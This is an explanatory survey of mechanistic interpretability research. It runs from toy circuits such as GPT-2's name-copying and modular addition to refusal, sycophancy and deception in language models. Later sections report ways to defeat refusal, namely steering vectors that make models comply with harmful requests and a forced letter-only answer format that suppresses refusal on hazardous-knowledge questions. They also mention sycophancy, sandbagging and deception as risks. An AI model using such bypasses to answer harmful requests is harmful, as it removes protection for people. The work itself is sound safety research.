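# From Toy Circuits to Safety-Relevant Behaviors: Did the Methods of Mechanistic Interpretability Transfer?

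## The toy studies and what they were meant to prepare for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them. Developers design how a network learns, but they do not write the procedure it ends up with. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good, and the developers usually cannot say what those weights compute. Researchers in this field try to work that out after training, usually in language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

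Much of the motivation for mechanistic interpretability is safety. A language model might flatter its users, mislead them or pursue a goal it does not disclose, and tests of its outputs alone could miss this. But researchers developed their methods on small, harmless skills, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. They explained each skill by a *circuit*, a small subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the behavior. They meant these toy studies as preparation for studying larger models and more serious behaviors.

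### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's basic task is to predict the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and writes to it by adding something. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*, and there is one at every token position.

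Two kinds of component write to the stream. An *attention head* moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. Researchers say the head "attends to" those positions. A "query" vector at the receiving position and "key" vectors at the positions being weighted determine the weights, and "value" vectors hold what the head copies. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector at that position through a large set of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector, and adds the result back to the stream.

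After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Since every component adds its output to the same stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this makes transformers unusually easy to take apart. However, the sum gives only each component's direct contribution. A head in layer 3 may matter mainly because a head in layer 8 reads its output, and to measure that indirect effect, researchers have to intervene in the model while it runs.

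### Copying a name in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The study examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*. A simple way to solve it is to list the names in the sentence, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

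GPT-2 small is good at this. The team generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model favored the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". But the measure compares only the two names, and quite a lot of probability went to other words. The correct name received only 49% on average.

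To find out which components produce the gap, the team needed a second sentence that kept the grammar and setting but lacked the information behind the answer. They swapped in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name now occurs twice, so no single person is the obvious recipient. Researchers call the original prompt *clean* and the contrast prompt *corrupted*.

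With such a pair, researchers can do *activation patching*. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its internal values. Then they run it on the clean prompt, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored value. The rest of the model runs as usual, and they measure the new logit difference. A large drop means that the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the logit difference doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the component may be irrelevant or another one may have compensated for its loss.

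*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in this study, is more selective. It overwrites only what one head sends along a chosen route, such as directly to the logits or into the queries of one later head. This let them trace the connections between components, called *edges*, as well as the components themselves.

The team started at the output and worked backwards. Path patching from every head to the logits identified a few heads in the last layers, three of which sharply lowered the logit difference when patched. The team named these three *Name Mover Heads*, because they attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. On average, 59% of their attention was on that name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring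 tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The team patched the routes into the Name Movers' queries to find out why these heads attend to Mary and not to John. This turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8, the *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for subject), which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and write information that reduces the Name Movers' attention to John. When the team patched all four at once, the Name Movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". The information consists of the name to avoid and the position of its first occurrence. In follow-up experiments that separated the two, the position had the larger effect.

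The team then went back one more step and looked for the heads that detect the repetition. *Duplicate Token Heads* attend from the second "John" to the first. *Induction Heads* detect the repetition indirectly. Earlier work had shown that these heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the score of B after the next A. They rely on *Previous Token Heads*, which record the preceding token at each position. In the example sentence, a Previous Token Head records "John" at the word "went", and an Induction Head at the second "John" attends to that record. The Induction Head's output then signals that the name is a repeat and indicates where it first occurred, which differs from the function researchers had first found for such heads.

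Two other groups of heads surprised the team. A pair of *Negative Name Mover Heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, the reverse of what the Name Movers do. The authors guessed that this keeps the model from becoming overconfident. When the team disabled all three Name Movers, they expected the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight *Backup Name Mover Heads*, which normally do something else or contribute little, had taken over. The authors suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

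The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but it includes 18% of the model's 144 heads. It leaves out the MLP layers. Disabling any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed the behavior, so the circuit depends on parts whose role the study does not explain.

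### How much a circuit accounts for

Researchers can measure whether a proposed circuit can do the task alone and whether the model needs it. Both measurements use a scale that runs from the logit difference in the corrupted condition to that in the clean run.

*Faithfulness* is the share of that distance which the circuit recovers when it is the only part left working, with corrupted or average values everywhere else:

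faithfulness = (circuit alone − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

*Necessity* is the share that the model loses when researchers remove the circuit and leave the rest intact:

necessity = (clean − circuit removed) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 3.5. With only the circuit working, the logit difference is 3.3, so faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) ÷ 3.5, or 80%. With the circuit removed, it is 1.9, so necessity is (4.0 − 1.9) ÷ 3.5, or 60%. The circuit alone can therefore produce 80% of the effect, and the rest of the model can produce 40% without it. These add up to more than 100%, which is a sign that some of the effect can be produced by either the circuit or the rest of the model.

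The Name Movers are an extreme case. They do the copying, but removing all three reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Their necessity is therefore about 0.05, with the corrupted baseline set to zero. A researcher who relied on removal alone would have dismissed these heads, even though they are the closest to the answer.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's. The circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it reached 87% of the model's performance. That is a good score by the standards of the field. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behavior, and add that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. But such a score can prove little, because a cruder circuit that Wang and colleagues built, without the backup and negative heads and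 with only some of the others, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they were proposing.

They therefore added a test of *completeness*. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar performance. This held when they removed heads at random or by whole groups. But when they searched for damaging combinations, they found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original effect, and they reported that the circuit failed this test. It did better on *minimality*, the requirement that every head in the circuit contribute to its performance, although some heads contributed as little as 1%.

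They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. So they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that mentioned John once more had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit, but they had derived the prediction from the mechanism.

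The account may not hold throughout its own task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found ordinary name-copying prompts on which the circuit and the full model behave differently. Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers remove components, according to results by Miller and colleagues cited in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The same results show that a circuit can match a model's average behavior on a task while poorly approximating its behavior on individual prompts. A score of 87% is therefore hard to compare with the same score from another study unless researchers describe the contrast prompts and replacement values they used.

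### Addition, in a small network and in large ones

The name-copying study examined one skill of a general language model, while the other standard example uses a network trained on only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 = 130 wraps round to 17.

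The network turned out to do something that few people would think of. It places each number on a circle, as an angle, and adds the numbers by adding the angles. In more detail:

1. The embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, represents each input number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency. Moving from *a* to *a* + 1 turns the angle by *k*/113 of a full circle.
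2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these values using the school identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching one for sines.
3. The output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

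The last step matters because a single frequency may barely separate a wrong answer from the right one. In the 60 + 70 example, the right answer, 17, scores 1 at frequency 14, and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, the wrong answer scores −0.99. The main network in the study uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

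The evidence for this account is much stronger than for name-copying. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five badly degrades the network's performance. Removing every other frequency component from the output cuts the test loss (the error on examples held back from training) by 70%, so those components were making the predictions slightly worse. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and five cosines made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

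Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study *grokking*, which networks of this kind show. The networks first memorize the training examples and fail on all others, then thousands of training steps later they quickly become accurate on new examples. By tracking the five frequencies through training, Nanda and colleagues found that the general algorithm had been forming gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came while the network was losing its memorized answers. A change that looks sudden from outside can thus build up slowly inside the network, and someone who knows the mechanism can measure that build-up.

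A later result on multiplication shows that researchers can miss a simple mechanism by using the wrong analytical tool. Small networks also learn modular multiplication, but earlier analyses found that it involved all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the earlier work's use of the mathematical transform suited to addition. It reports that under the transform suited to multiplication, the representation is sparse, as it is for addition, and that the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

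Large language models also learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four of these models, mainly Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other, randomly chosen arithmetic prompts. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. The circuit scores very well on faithfulness, the usual measure, averaging 96%. In those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, are enough to produce the answer.

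But each of these neurons follows a rule of thumb, and together they do not form an algorithm that one could write down in four steps. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a pattern in one of the operands. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. The authors call this a "bag of heuristics", and they assigned 91% of the important neurons to a type of heuristic. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the four operations did not quite share a single arithmetic circuit.

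*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a tidier account of the same ability. It reports that three language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and add them by a method related to the clock method. In one of the models, according to the paper, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer off it. The two accounts may overlap. In an example from Nikankin and colleagues, a neuron that is active when both numbers are odd follows a heuristic, but oddness is also a periodic property, the kind that positions on a circle encode. Nikankin and colleagues had already described earlier evidence of periodic codes as part of a more complex mechanism, and researchers at Anthropic later traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku along parallel paths.

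The circuits in the one-layer network and Llama 3 are both small, and both score well on faithfulness. But only the one-layer network's circuit comes with a short explanation of why it works on every input.

### What the authors said it was for

These researchers studied toy problems about drinks and clocks mainly to prepare for work on more realistic models. Nelson Elhage and colleagues published one of the field's founding papers, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal run from Anthropic. The paper analyzed toy models that had attention heads and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues expected some of their findings to carry over to realistic models, but said they were "a very long way from being able to fully reverse engineer" those. A follow-up on induction heads in the same journal made the link to safety explicit.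 Abilities, including dangerous ones, can appear abruptly during training, and the researchers hoped that studying one harmless case closely might yield "generalizable lessons for addressing safety problems in future systems".

Wang and colleagues presented their circuit as evidence that people could understand large models mechanistically, and wanted to extend the work "to both larger models and more complex tasks". They compared such narrow studies to the use of model organisms in biology, where researchers study a fly or a worm to learn about other species. They had already looked briefly at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found that some of the heads directly affecting its output did not attend to either name, which suggested something more complicated. Nanda and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They warned that it had required much manual effort on a task that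 a single circuit solves, whereas larger models use more and bigger circuits.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an essay by one of the field's founders, described the research of the day as an attempt "to create a foundation" for more ambitious aims. Sharkey and colleagues, some thirty researchers from across the field, spelled out several of those aims in 2025. Tests of inputs and outputs may fail to reveal that a model deceives its users, underperforms on purpose in evaluations, or tells people what they want to hear. Sharkey and colleagues proposed that interpretability could help detect such behavior by uncovering the mechanisms behind it. Barez and colleagues add the aim of verifying that a model lacks a capability. They argue that this requires looking inside the model, because a behavioral test can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

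The wording of these hopes varies a good deal. Finding a circuit for copying names in a model a thousand times larger would support the claim that the methods "scale to larger models", but it would not establish that they can "detect deception", which is a different kind of behavior.

### The tasks that stayed

For the most part, the practice tasks still have not given way to the behaviors they were meant to prepare for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four tasks. The authors chose two of them, indirect object identification and arithmetic, because others had studied them so much. The other two are multiple-choice tasks that few or no such studies had covered. One asks simple questions about the color of an object, with the answer in the prompt, and the other uses science questions from school exams. The authors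 added these because, as they reasonably argue, a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may be improving only on those. None of the four tasks involves refusing, flattering or deceiving. GPT-2 small, one of the benchmark's models, scores 92% on indirect object identification and at most 9% on any other task.

MIB also shows how routine the search for circuits has become. Wang and colleagues searched largely by hand. A program called ACDC automates part of the search by patching a model's edges one at a time and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. *Edge attribution patching* is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted signals on an edge by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that signal. This is less accurate because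 it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the signal. In MIB's comparison, gradient-based methods like this one and methods that learn which edges to delete were best at locating circuits.

Researchers still use the old tasks in 2026 for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists those reasons for name-copying: the answer is a single token, scoring is easy, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare against. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running its code, includes name-copying and modular addition among its replication tasks, along with matching brackets and finding the largest number in a list. Its open-ended questions extend to sarcasm and uncertainty. The name-copying circuit is now so well known that a language model can describe it from memory, so an AI agent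 that appears to rediscover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads and credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research.

### Three claims to test

Expecting toy work to carry over to safety involves separate claims about models, methods and people, any one of which could be true without the others.

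The claim about models is that safety-relevant behaviors have compact circuits. For refusal or deception to resemble the toy cases, a small share of a model's heads, neurons or edges would have to recover most of the behavior on its own, and removing that share would have to eliminate most of it. Each part would also need a function that can be described, such as a Name Mover's function of copying the name it attends to. The toy studies supply rough yardsticks for recovery. In GPT-2 small, 26 heads reach 87% faithfulness. In Llama 3 8B, a few heads and most of the MLP layers reach 96%, and the score stays high even with only about 200 neurons left in each of the later layers. This arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 meets the numerical standard more easily than the explanatory one, which suggests that a circuit can recover most of a behavior without being equally well explained.

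The claim about methods is that the procedure that found the toy circuits will also find the circuits behind safety-relevant behaviors. Sharkey and colleagues describe five stages, in which researchers define a task and a dataset, divide the model into components, use patching to isolate the relevant ones, work out what each does by repeated guessing and experiment, and check the result for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Every stage was easy for name-copying, starting with defining the task, because the question has a one-word answer. Other behaviors may not be as easy to study. If the procedure fails, the behavior could still have a compact circuit, as modular multiplication shows. A high score at the end also does not guarantee that researchers have found the mechanism, since Wang and colleagues' cruder circuit outscored their better one.

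One claim for the toy tasks is that they prepare researchers for safety work. Many researchers start with name-copying, the task used in the tutorial for TransformerLens, a widely used software library for this research. The tutorial teaches newcomers to explore a model and gives them code they can copy into their own projects. Students learn habits as well as techniques, such as asking what information a contrast prompt really removes, or distrusting a first explanation after seeing eight backup heads take over. Those habits could help someone investigate a deceptive model even if no one ever finds a circuit for deception. Some critics, though, think the tasks were too easy to teach much. The fair test is whether people with this training find out more about a misbehaving model than people without it.

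## Turning a safety behavior into a circuit task

Circuit methods work well on name-copying, which has a one-word answer and closely matched prompts. Researchers who want to find a circuit for refusal, deception or *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests) first have to turn the behavior into a task with a similar form. This is hard, and the simplified behavior may work differently from the original.

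### What circuit methods require

A one-token answer gives researchers a single place to measure. Refusals come fairly close, since many open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". But a model can also decline by changing the subject, and flattery or a misleading account can be spread across a whole reply.

The methods also need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts with the same format and length, as *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues built such pairs for two safety behaviors in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026). For refusal, they paired "Instructions to plant a bomb" with "Instructions to plant a flower". For sycophancy, the user asks for a critique of a haiku and says they love it in one prompt and hate it in the other. Only one word differs in each pair,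 but a bomb differs from a flower in topic as well as in harmfulness, so a component that responds to the difference could be tracking either.

Next, researchers need a number that measures how much a patch changed the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends a measure that varies continuously and roughly linearly with the logits, such as the logit difference. A yes-or-no score misses small effects, and probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. The choice of measure can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, on factual questions, one token position looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

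Circuit methods also assume that the model determines its behavior in one *forward pass*, a run through the layers that produces the next token. But a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, and each pass takes the tokens already written as input, so an early word can determine much of what follows.

Finally, researchers have to agree on what counts as the behavior, and for sycophancy they do not. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Although 94% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem, they disagreed about which behaviors qualify. Most counted open flattery, but they were divided on softened feedback and a deferential tone. Benchmark rankings also conflict. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, but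 as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which looks for excessive validation in personal advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids this problem by using narrow definitions. It defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This makes the task workable but leaves out subtler forms of sycophancy.

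Deception is even harder to turn into a circuit task because its definition refers to beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be carrying out a learned response, and one playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt designed to make a model lie may even change what the model believes, making its false statement honest. In all these cases, patching could still identify components that cause the false answers, but researchers would not know whether those components were a mechanism for deception.

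### Scoring the first word or the whole answer

For refusal, the simplest repair is to treat the opening word as the answer. Researchers choose the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "I", and add up their probabilities at the start of the reply. They then convert this sum, *P*, into log-odds:

refusal score = log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*))

A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and a probability of 0.05 gives about −2.9. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses this score for part of its work on refusal. The score is continuous and needs only one forward pass, and the methods used for name-copying apply to it unchanged.

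The opening word often indicates whether a reply is a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested this on questions about hazardous knowledge. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", versus 1.7% of other answers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals began with "I" or "As" (for "As a language model"), versus 0.8% of other answers. But Qwen refused so rarely that, by these figures, about 40% of the answers with those openings were not refusals. The score also misses anything that happens later in the reply, and it does not help with sycophancy or deception, which have no typical first word.

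Researchers can also have a second language model judge the whole reply, which works for any behavior that someone can describe. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, and its verdicts matched a human rater's 87% of the time on average. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since researchers would have to generate and judge new replies after every patch. A verdict on finished text also provides no gradient, so the fast methods for estimating edge effects cannot use it.

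Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore used the judge only to check their results. To locate the relevant attention heads, they took the model's own replies to both prompts in a pair and patched one head at a time. They then measured how likely the patched model was to produce the contrasting reply, compared with the original one:

log *P*(contrasting reply) − log *P*(original reply)

This covers every token and provides a gradient, but it compares two particular texts, so their wording and topic affect the score along with the behavior.

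They tested the selected heads by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs to change its behavior. Across all tasks, steering these heads worked better on average than steering heads chosen at random. But on the haiku task, steering a random 3% of heads could turn praise into criticism every time, so success there is poor evidence that a method has found the right heads. When they moved from haikus to another sycophancy dataset, steering succeeded only 10 to 30% of the time. The haiku pairs differ in the user's stated feeling about a poem, and a mechanism that responds to this feeling may be only a small part of sycophancy.

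### Comparing steered and unsteered answers

Cheng and colleagues run the same prompt with and without steering and compare the two runs token by token, instead of contrasting different prompts. Their main steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 80%. They also studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

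Their method extends patching to long answers as follows:

1. They generate an answer with steering and one without, and keep the prompts on which steering switched the model from refusing to complying, or the reverse.
2. They feed the steered answer to the model twice, once with steering and once without, so that both runs read the same text at every position.
3. At each position, they compare the most likely next token in the two runs. If the tokens differ, the measure is the logit of the steered choice minus that of the unsteered one. If they are the same, the position is left out.
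4. They estimate how much each edge contributes to this difference, using a more accurate version of edge attribution patching. It averages the gradient over ten steps between no steering and full steering.
5. They average the results over all positions and answers.

Suppose the steered model begins "Here are the steps" and the unsteered model would begin with "I". At the first position, the measure is the logit of "Here" minus the logit of "I". Both models then receive "Here" as input, and if both predict "are", the second position does not count. In Gemma, about 40,000 of 154,000 positions counted. The team also repeated the procedure using the unsteered answers as the text.

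Between 8% and 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect in the three models. Gemma, for example, needed 900 of 8,790 edges. The remaining edges recovered almost nothing by themselves, and random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. Two other methods learn the steering vector from example answers. The vectors from the three methods pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others.

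These figures cover only edges from the steering layer onwards, because steering changes nothing before it. The circuit therefore explains how an added vector leads to refusal or compliance, but not how the model recognizes a harmful request. The size of the circuit also depends on whether it is measured in edges or whole components. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* counts components, and found that 28 to 48% of them were needed to retain most or all of the steering effect.

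Cheng and colleagues then asked how the vector acts on attention heads. It could change where a head attends, through the queries and keys, or what it copies, through the values. They steered the model but kept every attention weight as it would have been without steering. Performance fell by only 8.8% on average, compared with 64% when they froze the values instead. Refusal steering thus works mainly by changing what the heads copy. The MLP layers also matter, since removing the vector's direct effect on them reduced performance by 45%, but the study does not analyze what these layers do.

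Because the same vector is added everywhere, its direct contribution through each head has a fixed direction, so the team could compare that direction with the model's vocabulary. For one head in Gemma, the closest tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", even though the steering vector itself matched only unrelated fragments. Other heads were less clear. One matched "never" and "malignant", but also "ciudad" and fragments such as "riffe" and "kna". The paper's figures show only tokens that the authors selected.

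They also thinned the vector by setting its less important entries to zero. Most of the effect survived when they removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, gave a range of 90 to 99%. In Llama, a vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries made the model comply with 83% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 87% for the full vector. But the nine entries could hardly make it refuse. When the full vector was used to induce refusal, Llama complied with 3% of harmless requests, compared with more than 95% for the thinned one.

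### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Multiple-choice questions meet most of the requirements without such repairs. The answer is a single letter, and researchers can create a contrast by adding a sentence to the prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses this format to study what it calls harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers a simple two-choice question correctly, but it often picks the wrong letter if the user first suggests they will use the answer to cause harm.

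On 129 such questions, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, about what guessing between two options would achieve. A model that identified the right answer and consistently avoided it would score close to zero.

To find the cause, the team used *features*, which are learned directions in a model's activations. Each is active on few inputs, and people can often describe it in words. One feature marks the correct answer, and some attention heads use it to select the right option. The team considered three explanations:

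- **The harmful statement changes which answer the model takes to be correct.** In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option, so this explains few of the errors at most.
- **The heads select the correct answer, but a later layer reverses the choice.** The heads themselves often attended to the wrong option, which rules this out as the main cause.
- **Refusal interferes with the heads.** The evidence supported this explanation.

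Normally, a feature in the heads' queries that signals the need for an answer matches the "correct answer" feature in the keys, which raises attention to the correct option. Under harm pressure, the queries also contain a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which interacts with "harm detection" features in the keys and lowers attention. The two effects compete, so both options receive similar attention, and the wrong one often receives slightly more. Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

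This resembles the name-copying circuit, in which the S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Movers' queries and so reduce attention to the repeated name. It also gives a fairly modest explanation for behavior that looks like deliberate withholding. The mechanism doesn't involve choosing a misleading answer, and accuracy near chance fits interference better than a plan to mislead.

Suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not reliably solve the problem, as it should have if harm detection lowers attention to that option. Increasing harm detection on the *wrong* option did help, raising accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many layers and features. It presents the work as preliminary, and the evidence comes from steering tests, without a faithfulness score for the whole circuit.

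### How a forced letter changes refusal

Multiple-choice questions are convenient, but models may not refuse them as they would open questions. Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both as multiple choice and as an open question without options. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they usually refused the open one. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused.

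The main cause of the drop in refusal was the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the options themselves. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of its refusal token was about 0.5 when it saw the options without further instructions. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice made little consistent difference, but telling it to reply with only a letter reduced the probability to about 0.05.

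The multiple-choice format changed the model's internal state as well as its output. This matters because a model that must write a letter cannot start with "I", so the change in output alone could reflect only obedience to the format. Refusal has a characteristic direction in a model's activations, and Llama's activations on the open questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with it. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In open answers, the refusal token's probability rose gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice format, it stayed near zero in every layer, and the model selected a letter between layers 15 and 18.

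The team also removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter scores. This lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal token from below 0.01 to 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. So the heads that select a letter seem to compete with refusal, but removing them restored only a small part of it. In Qwen, refusal did not return, and the difference in direction was weak.

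Harm pressure differs because the user states a harmful purpose, while the questions themselves may be innocent. Claude's refusal features were clearly active despite the multiple-choice format. But the mechanism Anthropic found depends on where attention heads attend, while Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering in open answers hardly uses this pathway. The models and methods also differ, so the format may not explain the discrepancy. Even so, we can't assume that a circuit for choosing the wrong letter also explains refusal in words until someone has tested both in the same model.

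### Refusals decided in written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Without this step, whether a model refuses is largely settled by the time it starts its reply, so it makes sense to look for the cause in a single forward pass. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examined refusal in models that reason first: GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and three smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones.

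For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the outcome were settled before the reasoning began, scores would vary no more across chains than within one. In all four models, fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of scores within a chain averaged only 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the answer.

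To find where the model decides whether to comply, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. On many other prompts, the models refused regardless of their reasoning. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On a request about identity theft, the model always refused when its reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

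This makes a single forward pass a poor unit of analysis for such models. Patching at the first word of the final answer would mostly show how the model reads a decision it has already written down. Patching at the end of the prompt might explain the first sentence of the reasoning, which would be useful for the DeepSeek model but much less so for GPT-OSS-20B. The token-by-token method covers more positions, but it feeds both runs the same text, so it cannot show how a component changes the outcome by changing what the model writes next. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off Qwen's reasoning, as did Epifantsev and colleagues.

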